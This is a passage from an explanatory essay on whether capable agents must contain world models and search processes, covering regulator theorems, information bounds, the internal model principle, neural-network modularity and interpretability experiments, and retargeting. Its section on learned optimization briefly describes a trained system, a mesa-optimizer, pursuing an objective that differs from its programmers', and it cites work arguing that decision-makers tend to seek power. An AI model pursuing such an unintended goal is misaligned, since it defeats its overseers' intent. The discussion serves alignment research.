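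But a lookup table can behave like that too. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that none of the three results (the 1970 theorem, this repair and the paper's own extension) implies anything about structure on its own. Wentworth made the same distinction between behavior and structure in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, where he gives the Good Regulator theorem "zero credit" as a step towards the agent-structure conjecture.

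### When the task comes later

Wentworth's second repair, which others have nicknamed the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, does have implications for the system's internals. The system first receives an observation $x$ and stores something about it in a memory $M(x)$. It then receives a second input $y$, which determines the task, and must act on the basis of $M(x)$ and $y$ alone. The memory is an information bottleneck, since $x$ can affect the action only through it.

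In the simplest case, $y$ reveals nothing more about the state $s$ of the world. If $u(s,r,y)$ is the utility of action $r$ in task $y$, the best action is the one that maximises

$$\sum_s P(s \mid x)\,u(s,r,y).$$

This sum depends on the observation only through the posterior. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the system should act the same way after either one in any given task, so a memory that distinguishes them stores more information than the tasks require.

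Now take two observations with different posteriors, and suppose the set of tasks is rich enough to include one for which the best actions differ. If the memory were the same after both observations, the system would have to act in the same way in that task, and at least one of the actions would be wrong. So the memory has to distinguish them. Together the two steps give

$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

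The smallest memory that allows optimal action therefore has one value for each posterior. This is the sense in which Wentworth says the memory must be a model. He assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal policy, but says the result holds without this assumption.

For example, a corridor is equally likely to be open or blocked. The maze program reads it twice with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. If both readings are "open", the probability that the corridor is open is

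$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99.$$

If both readings are "blocked", the probability that the corridor is open is about 0.01. If the readings differ, it is 0.5, whichever came first. The program then goes elsewhere and later receives the length of a detour round the corridor. Taking the corridor adds no steps if it is open and ten if it is blocked. The detour adds either three steps or seven.

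| Readings | How often | Chance that the corridor is open | Best choice if the detour costs 3 | Best choice if the detour costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "open" | 41% | 0.99 | Corridor | Corridor |
| One of each, in either order | 18% | 0.5 | Detour | Corridor |
| Both "blocked" | 41% | 0.01 | Detour | Detour |

The four possible pairs of readings produce only three posteriors, and the program needs exactly three memory values. It can discard the order of the readings, which reduces what it stores from 1.68 bits to 1.50 on average. It can't discard the fact that they disagreed, because it would then make the wrong choice for one of the two detour lengths. If the detour always took three steps, two values would be enough, and the program could store its decision instead of any estimate of the corridor. It has to store the estimate only because the length of the detour isn't known yet.

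A reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The theorem supports this only to the extent that such networks act optimally, face a varied enough set of tasks, and store as little as possible. A program with plenty of memory can keep all its sensor readings and act just as well.

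Optimality also matters. If the program has only two memory values and treats conflicting readings as "open", it makes a mistake only when the readings conflict and the detour is the short one. If both detours are equally likely, its average number of steps rises from 2.82 to 3.00. Most observers would still call that good performance, but the program's memory no longer distinguishes conflicting readings, which give no evidence either way, from readings that agree on "open".

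### Bits of observation and bits of control

Other results put a number on what a system must know. The oldest of these is by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, and *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* (December 2025) explains it with a guessing game. It uses *mutual information*, which is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A).$$

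Here $X$ is the state of the environment, $A$ is an action, and $Y$ is the state one step later. A *blind* policy chooses its action independently of $X$, so the mutual information between $X$ and $A$ is zero. Blind policies can still reduce entropy. Earplugs, for example, reduce noise without registering any sound. Noise-cancelling headphones are not blind, because they have to pick up a sound to produce the wave that cancels it.

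If $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$ is the reduction in entropy that a policy achieves, and $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution, the theorem states that

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

Each bit of reduction beyond the best blind result therefore requires at least one bit of information about the state.

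In the game, a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and the player enters a string too. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, and may see some of the computer's digits before entering a string. For instance, a player who sees two digits copies them and enters 1 for the other three.

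In this game $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is 1 bit. A blind player can turn only one string into 00000, and this helps most when that string and 00000 are equally likely and nothing else is possible. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the results can then infer how much the player knew, at a minimum:

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Reduction from 5 bits | Least information the theorem implies |
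|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The inference is safe but weak. If a player sees three digits, the inference does not count them, because a blind policy could have done as well from a different starting distribution.

The reverse inference also fails, because an action can carry information about the state without achieving anything. If a player sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one, the action has the maximum five bits of mutual information with the state, but it never matches the computer's string and the output is as random as before. The post therefore treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

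The theorem concerns actions, but it has a consequence for memory. If the state can influence the action only through some internal variable, that variable must carry at least as much information about the state as the action does. A player who achieves the full five bits of reduction must therefore have stored at least four bits of information about the computer's string between seeing it and typing.

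### The information in an optimal policy

The guessing game lasts for one step, and its goal is unusual. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider agents that maximise reward over many steps. Their environment is of the same type as in the extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues, with $n$ states, $m$ actions and a table of transition probabilities. They ask how much someone who knows nothing about that table would learn from being told which policy is optimal for a single known reward function. The answer is exactly

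$$I(\text{environment};\text{optimal policy}) = n\log_2 m \text{ bits}.$$

The observer starts by regarding every possible transition table as equally likely. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. The reward varies with the state. The result is the same whether the agent maximises its average reward, its discounted reward or its total reward over a fixed number of steps, with one exception for agents that look only one step ahead.

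The proof shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the space of environments. Suppose policy A goes left in some state and policy B goes right there. In any environment where A is optimal, swapping the effects of "left" and "right" in that state, and doing the same wherever else the two policies differ, produces a new environment where B does exactly as well as A did in the old one. B is therefore optimal in the new environment. The swap preserves volume and pairs each environment where A is optimal with one where B is optimal, so the two sets are the same size. Exact ties between policies are possible, but only in a set of environments with zero volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to $1/m^n$ of the space, which gives $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

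With 20 states and 5 actions, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this comes to 46.4 bits. The environment's transition table has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about one fortieth of a bit for each. Competence at one goal thus requires far less information than competence at all the goals in the extraction theorem.

Writing the policy down takes the same number of bits, $n \log_2 m$, because it specifies one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states. Under these assumptions, every bit of an optimal policy is information about the environment. A policy chosen by coin tosses is just as long but carries no information about the environment. The information therefore depends on the observer knowing that the policy is optimal and which reward it is optimal for.

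The result also depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues show that it holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. This condition rules out much ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that "left" usually moves a program to the left. An observer who already knows that the exit is always to the right and that nothing is ever in the way learns nothing new from the optimal policy.

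The result doesn't yet cover agents that have memory, choose at random, see only part of the state or act suboptimally. Harwood and colleagues leave these cases to future work. They also say the result makes no claim about the form or implementation of a world model. Because the agents it does cover have no memory, the bits must lie in whatever determines the policy, such as a program's code or a network's weights.

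### Controllers that keep step with the world

Control theory has its own argument that good control requires a model, the *internal model principle*. In its usual form, the principle is that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* (2025) explains an abstract version that W. M. Wonham published in 1976.

A controller with state $w$ and an environment with state $s$ form a joint system $x = (s,w)$, which changes at each step by a fixed rule $\alpha$. The function $\gamma$ picks out the controller's part, so that $\gamma(s,w) = w$. Some joint states are good, and the controller succeeds if the system stays among them. The theorem then needs two further assumptions:

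- *Feedback structure*: while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
- *Detectability*: if the system starts in two different joint states from which it stays good, the controller's states will differ at some point.

The feedback condition means that the controller follows a rule of its own, $\bar\alpha$, with $\bar\alpha(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$ for every good state $x$. Detectability then implies that each controller state corresponds to only one joint state. If it corresponded to two, the controller would behave identically forever after both, which detectability rules out. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* separates the two steps in the same way in a more general version of the theorem.

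For example, a lamp has to be on at night and off in the morning, afternoon and evening. Its controller is a counter that cycles from 1 to 4, advances at each change of phase, and lights the lamp at 4. If the counter starts in step with the day, the lamp is always in the right state, and anyone who reads the counter can tell the time of day and predict the next phase. The counter is a model of both state and dynamics, but it covers only what will happen anyway, not what a different action would do.

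If a light sensor replaces the counter, the lamp works just as well, and better during an eclipse, but the theorem no longer applies because the lamp's next state depends on the light outside. The usual reason for the feedback condition is that a regulator of this kind responds only to errors, so when there is no error, the controller runs without outside input. Most systems that people call agents keep taking in information even when things are going well. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Harwood's first suggestion for applying the principle to agents is to relax this condition.

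A reader of Harwood's explanation complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied that this sounded about right, and that Wonham's further claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they are doing their job. He also points out that detectability can depend on how states are labelled, since two environment states can be counted as one to satisfy the condition if it never matters to the controller which of them holds. For some systems this leaves a single state on each side, and the controller is then a "model" of the environment only in the trivial sense that one dot is a model of another. The correspondence is also symmetrical, so the day models the counter as well as the counter models the day.

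*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) extends this objection to Conant and Ashby. It argues that both results define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that don't use one, so neither result is evidence that models are necessary. According to the paper, a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system. The counter arguably does this, but the theorem would apply equally to a controller that didn't.

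### Length limits and lookup tables

A limit on capacity can also apply to the program itself. A program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language. A program that computes a function stays the same length no matter how many inputs it is given, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for each one. An observer who knows a program's length can therefore rule out that it is a lookup table once the program has answered enough questions correctly.

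*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how many are enough. It assumes that the table stores a code for every input and every output, and that frequent entries get shorter codes. If there are $E$ entries in total and entry $i$ occurs $n_i$ times, the table takes up at least

$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{E}{n_i} \text{ bits}.$$

When all the entries are different, this is $E \log_2 E$. A program of a million bits can then hold at most about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 input-output pairs. If it gives the right answer to more inputs than that, it isn't a lookup table.

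The maze table of 2,097,150 rows would need about 52 million bits by this formula if the four moves were equally common. A table whose rows are in a fixed order needs only about 4.2 million bits, because it doesn't have to store its inputs, just two bits per row for the move. A compact mapping program would still be far shorter. For 30 steps instead of 20, the ordered table takes about 4.3 billion bits, while the mapping program stays the same length.

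A length limit therefore excludes tables effectively, but only tables. Altair's sketch of a theorem about agent structure uses such a limit. The post notes that a short program might compute a different function that happens to agree with the expected one on every input tested. Its readers suggested other programs that would pass. One can't work out an answer but can check it, so it tries every possibility in turn. Another divides its input by some number and looks up the remainder in a small table. Harwood accepts that such hybrids pass, arguing that the division captures something about the function. A program that follows the left-hand wall is also short enough to pass, although it has no map.

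The filter is weaker for neural networks because they are very long. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, enough to hold the 20-step maze table hundreds of times over, so no amount of testing on those mazes could rule out that the network contains the table. In a larger domain, the formula would rule out a pure table after about 275 million correct answers, if the questions and the answers were all different. A mixture of tables and computation would still be possible, and one of the post's readers observed that almost all real programs are such mixtures.

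### Form, place and origin

These results don't determine what form the information takes. In the corridor example, the three memory values could be the probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, or they could be the letters A, B and C, with a six-row table that gives the best choice for each combination of letter and detour. Wentworth acknowledges this freedom when he describes the memory as isomorphic to the posterior, meaning that the two correspond one to one.

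In the original maze, the freedom is large enough that the lookup table qualifies again. Suppose the sensor never makes a mistake. Where two histories first differ, the program saw a wall in one and no wall in the other, at the same place in the maze. No maze is compatible with both, so every history has its own posterior. For a rich enough set of tasks, the smallest sufficient memory is then a complete record of the observations, or anything equivalent to it. Both the mapping program's grid and the row number in the table qualify. Distinguishing them requires a further condition, such as that a simple function can read the walls from the memory.

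The results also don't show where the information is stored. Suppose a program has almost no memory but can drop crumbs as it moves through the maze, and chooses its route by looking at them. Its earlier observations can then affect its later choices only through the crumbs. If the program acts optimally on a rich set of tasks, the crumbs must encode the posterior. The theorem therefore applies to the floor of the maze, and whether the program contains a model depends on whether the floor is part of the program.

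A different problem is that a system's information may come from its designer. In the comments on Wentworth's 2022 post, a reader imagined discovering a security flaw and setting a computer to exploit it automatically after 24 hours. From outside, the computer seems to take over a large part of the internet, but it has no world model and does no planning. Its owner supplied all the relevant knowledge. A virus that makes a whole population cough is a similar case, though its "designer" may be natural selection. Another reader replied that neither steers the world robustly, because the exploit stops working once someone fixes the flaw, and immune systems adapt to the virus.

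The reply is that a designer can build in facts that are the same on every occasion, such as what "left" does or how to search a grid, but not facts that vary in ways he can't predict. The bits that Harwood and colleagues count in a memoryless policy can all be of the first kind. The maker of the maze table worked out the right move for every history, but he didn't know which maze the program would face. The table therefore has to take in enough information while it runs to select the right row. After 20 binary observations, that information is at most 20 bits.

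## Contained as a separate part with an interface

The bits a system has to store could be in one place or spread across the whole system. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth asks for the world model and the search process each to have a definite place, as a subsystem mostly isolated from everything else. Each subsystem exchanges information with the rest of the system only through a fixed set of inputs and outputs, which he calls an API (application programming interface), a term borrowed from programming.

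Wentworth claims that a search process interacts with the rest of the system only through the problem it receives and the plan it returns. In the mapping program, the search process could be a routine that receives a map, a starting square and an exit, and returns a list of moves. The rest of the program uses the moves but never the routine's intermediate results, such as the list of squares already checked.

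Wentworth is less definite about the world model. He pictures a data structure that takes in observations and probably updates itself. The search process should be able to query it, but he leaves open what the queries look like. Goals probably contain pointers into the model. "Reach the exit" would then refer to a variable in the program's map, and if the program corrected the exit's position, the same goal would send it to the new position.

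These two descriptions are slightly inconsistent. If the search process queries the model while it works, its interface must include those queries and their answers, not only a problem and a plan. The mapping program avoids this by handing over its whole map at the start. A comment on Wentworth's post suggests another way to avoid it, by converting the problem into a different one. A program could translate the maze into a logical formula, give the formula to a general-purpose solver, and translate the solution back into moves. The solver would be a search process by Wentworth's definition, but it would never query a model of the maze.

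### Markov blankets

Wentworth expresses isolation with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. In this diagram, each arrow points from a cause to its direct effect:

$$\text{maze} \to \text{problem} \to \text{search} \to \text{plan} \to \text{moves}$$

"Search" stands for the routine's internal computation. This computation depends on the maze and influences the moves, so all three are correlated. But someone who already knows the problem and the plan learns nothing more about the computation from the maze or the moves. The problem and the plan therefore form a Markov blanket around the search.

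In any diagram of this kind without loops, a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects form a blanket around it. Suppose, for example, that the search sometimes misses the shortest route, and the program cuts its plan short when the battery is low. If the plan has five moves, the search must have found a five-move route if the battery is full, but may have found a longer one if the battery is low. An observer who knows the problem and the plan can therefore still learn something about the search from the battery level, so the blanket has to include this other cause of the plan.

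*Conditional mutual information* measures how much leaks across a blanket. If $S$ is the inside, $O$ the outside and $B$ the blanket, the leakage is

$$I(S;O \mid B) = H(S \mid B) - H(S \mid B, O).$$

This is the number of bits that the outside still reveals about the inside to someone who knows the blanket. It is zero if the blanket is perfect.

Physical systems rarely have perfect blankets. Wentworth gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in his brain's world model. The ray affects the model from outside without going through the interface, but he allows this because its effect is random noise. The blanket only has to be statistical, which means that approximately no information crosses it except through the interface.

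For example, suppose one bit in the routine's memory records whether it has checked a certain square, and the problem fixes the value of that bit. If a cosmic ray flips the bit on one run in a million, an observer who knows when rays strike gains about 0.00002 bits of information about its value. If instead a faulty wire overwrites the bit on one run in ten with the reading of a light sensor that is on half the time, the leakage is about 0.05 bits, more than 2,000 times as much. Wentworth doesn't say how much leakage is too much.

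Blankets are easy to find if they can be large. Everything inside the lookup table depends on the history it receives, so that history and the resulting action form a blanket around it. The table still doesn't qualify, because a search process must take in a problem and output a plan. A bigger table that stored a complete route for every combination of map, start and exit would meet that requirement. Wentworth's account sets strict conditions on the boundary of a search process but almost none on its inside, so the bigger table would count as one, and its enormous size is the only reason to object.

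### An agent that never stores a belief

In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint describes an agent that has no separate world model but, he claims, ends up with the same plan as an agent that has one. He assumes that both modelling and planning work by some kind of gradient descent, which improves a solution through many small steps. The agent starts with any plan and repeats these steps:

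1. Sample several models of the world.
2. Score each model by how well it meets the modelling objective, such as fitting the observations.
3. For each model, adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true. The higher the model's score, the larger the adjustment.

The agent keeps the plan but not the models or their scores. Its memory never contains a best model so far or a probability distribution over models. Flint says that someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell which part was modelling and which was planning.

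Suppose there are two models of where a target is on a line. One puts it at 0 and has weight 0.2, and the other puts it at 10 and has weight 0.8. The plan is a position $x$, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. The weighted gradient is

$$0.2 \cdot 2(x-0) + 0.8 \cdot 2(x-10) = 2(x-8),$$

so the plan stops changing at $x = 8$. If the agent starts at 0 and moves by a tenth of the gradient each time, it goes to 1.6, then 2.88, then 3.90, and after 30 rounds it is within 0.01 of 8. An agent with separate parts would first work out and store the belief "0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.8", and then search for the position with the lowest expected loss. That position is also 8, where the expected loss is 16, compared with 20 at the more probable location. Flint's agent doesn't even need probabilities. Scores of 1 and 4 would lead to the same place, because only their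 ratio matters.

In this example, the algebra proves that the two agents agree. Flint supports the general claim by appealing to convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent, but doesn't give one. Standard theorems of this kind apply when the loss has a single valley and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. If the loss has several valleys, the two agents could settle in different ones.

One reply is that the scores still function as beliefs. If both models had weight 0.5, the plan would converge to 5, so the agent's estimate of the world still determines what it does. A reader asked Flint whether finding the best models still requires modelling that is independent of planning. In the algorithm as he wrote it, it does, because a model's score doesn't depend on the plan. The scoring routine therefore has its own narrow interface, which takes a model and the observations and returns a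 number. Flint's agent has a world model if a query can consist of submitting a possible world and getting back its score, a question that Wentworth left open. Flint suspected that he could entangle modelling and planning further, but he didn't show how.

The other reply is that Flint's agent needs more computation, which he concedes will generally be the case. In the example, it scores models 60 times in 30 rounds, while the agent with separate parts scores each model once. When the goal changes, Flint's agent has to start again, whereas the other can reuse its stored belief. In a later comment, Flint describes his entangled agent as "equally-good", which is true only if the amount of computation doesn't matter.

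Perhaps the most efficient version of such an agent has to separate modelling from planning. Flint said this would be very interesting to show, but he didn't claim to have shown it. He gave a suggestive example in which a computer deploys simple robots to collect a resource, and each day makes more robots like the previous day's best. If this process has a world model and a planner, they are spread over the computer, the robots and their surroundings. To speed it up, an engineer could train a predictor on video from the robots and have the computer search for designs that the predictor rates highly. The faster system has an obvious world model and search process. But Flint thought that separating the two might be just one architecture that human engineers had settled on, and he doubted that all natural processes would use it.

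### Clusters in the weights

Whether training produces separate parts is an empirical question, and "parts" can mean two things in a neural network. They can be groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest, or groups of internal states that exchange little information with other groups while the network runs. A system can have one kind without the other. An ordinary processor uses the same circuits to update the mapping program's map and to search it, so its wiring isn't divided into those two parts, but the program has a clear interface between them.

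Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for parts in the weights. They treated each network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of a weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm then divided the graph into 12 clusters $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$ so as to make this quantity small:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{weight of connections leaving } X_i}{\text{total weight of connections at neurons in } X_i}.$$

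The n-cut divided by 12 is roughly the share of connection weight that crosses a cluster's boundary. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result. The table gives these shares for some of their networks. Pruning had removed 90% of the weights from all except the last network.

| Network and task | Share crossing boundaries | Same weights, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
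| Recognise a handwritten digit (trained with dropout) | 70% | 77% |
| Add two digits shown side by side | 71% | 77% |
| Recognise a digit from two examples side by side | 74% | 75% |
| Memorise random labels for 3,000 random images | 73% | 76% |
| Fail to learn random labels for 60,000 random images | 78% | 78% |
| Recognise a digit (small convolutional network) | 87% | 84% |
| Recognise objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 34.4% | 34.9% |

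Clusters seem to develop when a network learns something, since the network that learned nothing had none beyond chance. They were clearer when the task had two halves that the network could process independently before combining the results. But small convolutional networks were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled versions, and the difference for ResNet-50, though statistically clear, was tiny. To test whether different regions specialise in different kinds of input, Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of lines, but the mixture didn't produce more clustering than the lines alone.

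Even in the best of the digit networks, about 70% of the connection weight crossed the boundaries, so the parts don't look isolated. Weight also doesn't measure information, because a strong connection can carry a signal that never varies. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a functionally modular system. In Filan's interview with Wentworth for the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth calls the graph measures "hacky". He wants to measure the information flowing between subsystems, but says there is no nice way to quantify it. Conditional mutual information is an obvious candidate in principle, but estimating it for thousands of neurons at once would take an impractical amount of data.

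### Neurons for languages, but not for subjects

Research on language models has moved from examining connections to removing neurons and measuring the effects. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They measured how active each of 939,008 neurons was on four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code), and separately on questions from four groups of academic subjects. A neuron with no preference would have 25% of its activity in each category.

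No neuron had more than 60% of its activity in one subject, although a linear probe could identify the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 60%, depending on the model. The researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons that most favoured one category and subtracted the damage from switching off the same number of random neurons. Predictions for that category worsened by 1.82 to 3.37 nats on average, while predictions for the others hardly changed. In the largest model, switching off the Chinese neurons worsened predictions by 8.58 nats per token on Chinese text and 0.013 on English. An increase of 8.58 nats makes the correct next token about 5,000 times less probable, on a geometric average.

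The subjects were easy to read from the activations but had no neurons of their own, so a successful probe implies little about separate parts. Armstrong and colleagues explain the contrast between languages and subjects by the training data. Chinese and English use largely different tokens, so training adjusts different neurons for each, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. They infer this from the contrast itself, which other explanations also fit. They also somewhat overstate the result for subjects, since switching off a subject's neurons damaged that subject more than the others, by a factor of up to 2.4.

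The language and code groups aren't isolated in Wentworth's sense either. Removing the code neurons lowered the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. The selective neurons are scattered through the weight matrices, and every block of 128 neurons contains at least one. That matters for compressing a model block by block, but it isn't evidence against separate parts, because reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

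Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons without choosing the categories in advance. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that neurons are highly active on the texts in their own module and no module is too small. It meets these two aims better than standard clustering methods. But it assigns every neuron to exactly one module even if the network has no real modules, so a good partition is only weak evidence that the network has separate parts.

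In both cases the groups correspond to kinds of text, while Wentworth divides parts by role. A model could have completely separate neurons for Chinese without having a separate world model or search process.

### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a division by role, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary (roughly, each word), they averaged over 1,000 texts to find the direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely to produce that word, now or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. They account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and they carry meaningful content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues call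 combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

Many processes in the model read from the J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8, and "spider" is active in the J-space although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. In another test, the same swap of one concept for another, such as France for China, could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

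One of their controls resembles a test for a Markov blanket. They divided the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate concept, such as the spider, into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the inside part redirected the model's answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%, although the rest accounts for most of the variation. When they repeated the second swap while holding the concept's J-space values at their original level, so that the change couldn't reach the answer through the J-space, the success rate fell to 6%. When the model only had to name a concept it had chosen, the same control reduced the rate from 5% to zero. For these tasks, then, the J-space carries nearly all of the influence, as a blanket would. However, success rates don't measure leakage in bits, and the researchers had picked the concepts.

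For other tasks, the information bypasses the J-space. After reading a passage in Spanish, the model could name a famous author who wrote in that language, and replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement. So the J-space is at most a blanket between the model's processing of the text and certain uses of the result, such as reporting it or reasoning from it.

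The weights reflect this organisation to some extent, because some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) are specialised for a role rather than a topic. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that best relay J-space content from one word to later ones. When they switched these heads off, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off equally many random heads didn't reduce it. Switching off the relay heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

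The J-space can also hold something like a plan. While the model completed a rhyming couplet, "fight" was active at the start of the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. In Wentworth's terms, this is good evidence for a plan that the rest of the system uses. The experiment doesn't identify a subsystem that received the problem of finding a rhyme and returned that plan. The paper also says it provides no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules.

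## Search and goals identified by changing the target

The rhyme experiment of Gurnee and colleagues suggests a criterion for search that doesn't require establishing where the search process begins and ends, though the experiment didn't locate such a process. The criterion is that a system contains a search process with a goal if someone can change an identifiable part of the system so that it competently pursues a different goal. This change is called *retargeting*.

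The mapping program meets the criterion. It keeps the exit's coordinates in memory, and if someone overwrites them with those of another square, it finds a route to that square. The program that follows the left-hand wall doesn't meet the criterion, since no part of it specifies a destination. Competence at reaching the new target matters because almost any damage to a program will make it end up somewhere else.

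### Optimizers and retargetable search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its algorithm and not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching, so the only optimizer involved is the person who designed it.

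*Risks from Learned Optimization* is mainly about optimizers produced by training. Training is itself a search for network weights that score well on an objective chosen by programmers. If the resulting network also searches, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the programmers'. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, it may learn to look for red things.

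If a system represents its objective explicitly, someone who finds the representation can replace it, so optimizers in this sense should be retargetable. Hubinger and colleagues don't propose retargeting as a test. They concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. *Searching for Search* takes up their definition and concludes that we don't know what "search" is as a general class of computation.

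Retargeting is central to Wentworth's account. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a search process as accepting a fairly broad range of goals, so whoever controls its input can give it another goal. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) applies this to AI safety. Researchers would find the system's search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, then set that concept as the search's input. The proposal assumes that the system has a search process and that its concepts correspond to ones people can recognise. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail, and that choosing the right target remains a separate problem.

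He adds in the comments that a search process will often call itself on subproblems. A program that has to leave a locked maze might first search for a route to the key. Retargeting should then change only the outermost call, the one for the exit. Changing the call for the key would send the program somewhere else first without changing its final goal.

### Input, parameters and internal edits

Different ways of changing a system's target provide different evidence. Retargeting *by input* means giving the system another goal through its usual channel, such as by typing in a new exit. A policy already takes the goal as an input, so success shows only that the policy works for many goals.

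Retargeting *by parameters* means changing the numbers that define the system or the process that produced it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal version. Let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a decision-maker with parameter $\theta$ brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The decision-maker is *simply retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameter such that, for every $\theta$,

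$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta) > p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

In Turner and Tadepalli's example, the video-game character Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die ($A$), or survive and eat a cherry or an apple ($B$). The parameter is a list of the utilities of the ghost, the cherry and the apple. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, Pac-Man goes to the ghost. Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry sends him to the cherry. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two send him to the ghost and four to a fruit. They prove a general theorem of this kind and use it to argue that many decision-makers tend to keep their options open.

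The condition is deliberately broad, and a rule can meet it without searching or being competent at anything. A decision-maker that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time, whatever the utilities are. No parameter favours the ghost, so the condition holds trivially. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, runs into the ghost on 1 and survives otherwise also qualifies, because swapping 1 with 2 changes the result.

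Turner and Tadepalli also point out that retargetability, as they apply it to machine learning, is a property of the training process. The parameter is the reward function, and retargeting means training again with a different reward. Any effective training method would pass this test, including one that fills in a lookup table. The result is evidence about the trained system only if the change is too small to contain the new behaviour.

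Retargeting *by internal edit* means overwriting an internal state while the system runs, without changing its input or weights. Wentworth proposes this method, and researchers attempted it on the maze network. Unlike changing the input, it identifies a part that the rest of the system uses.

### A lookup table that takes goals

A table can pass all of these tests. Suppose a maze is a 10 × 10 grid with fixed walls, and the program always receives its current cell as input. The table has one entry for every combination of current cell and goal cell, or 10,000 entries. Each entry is one of four moves, so the table takes up 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

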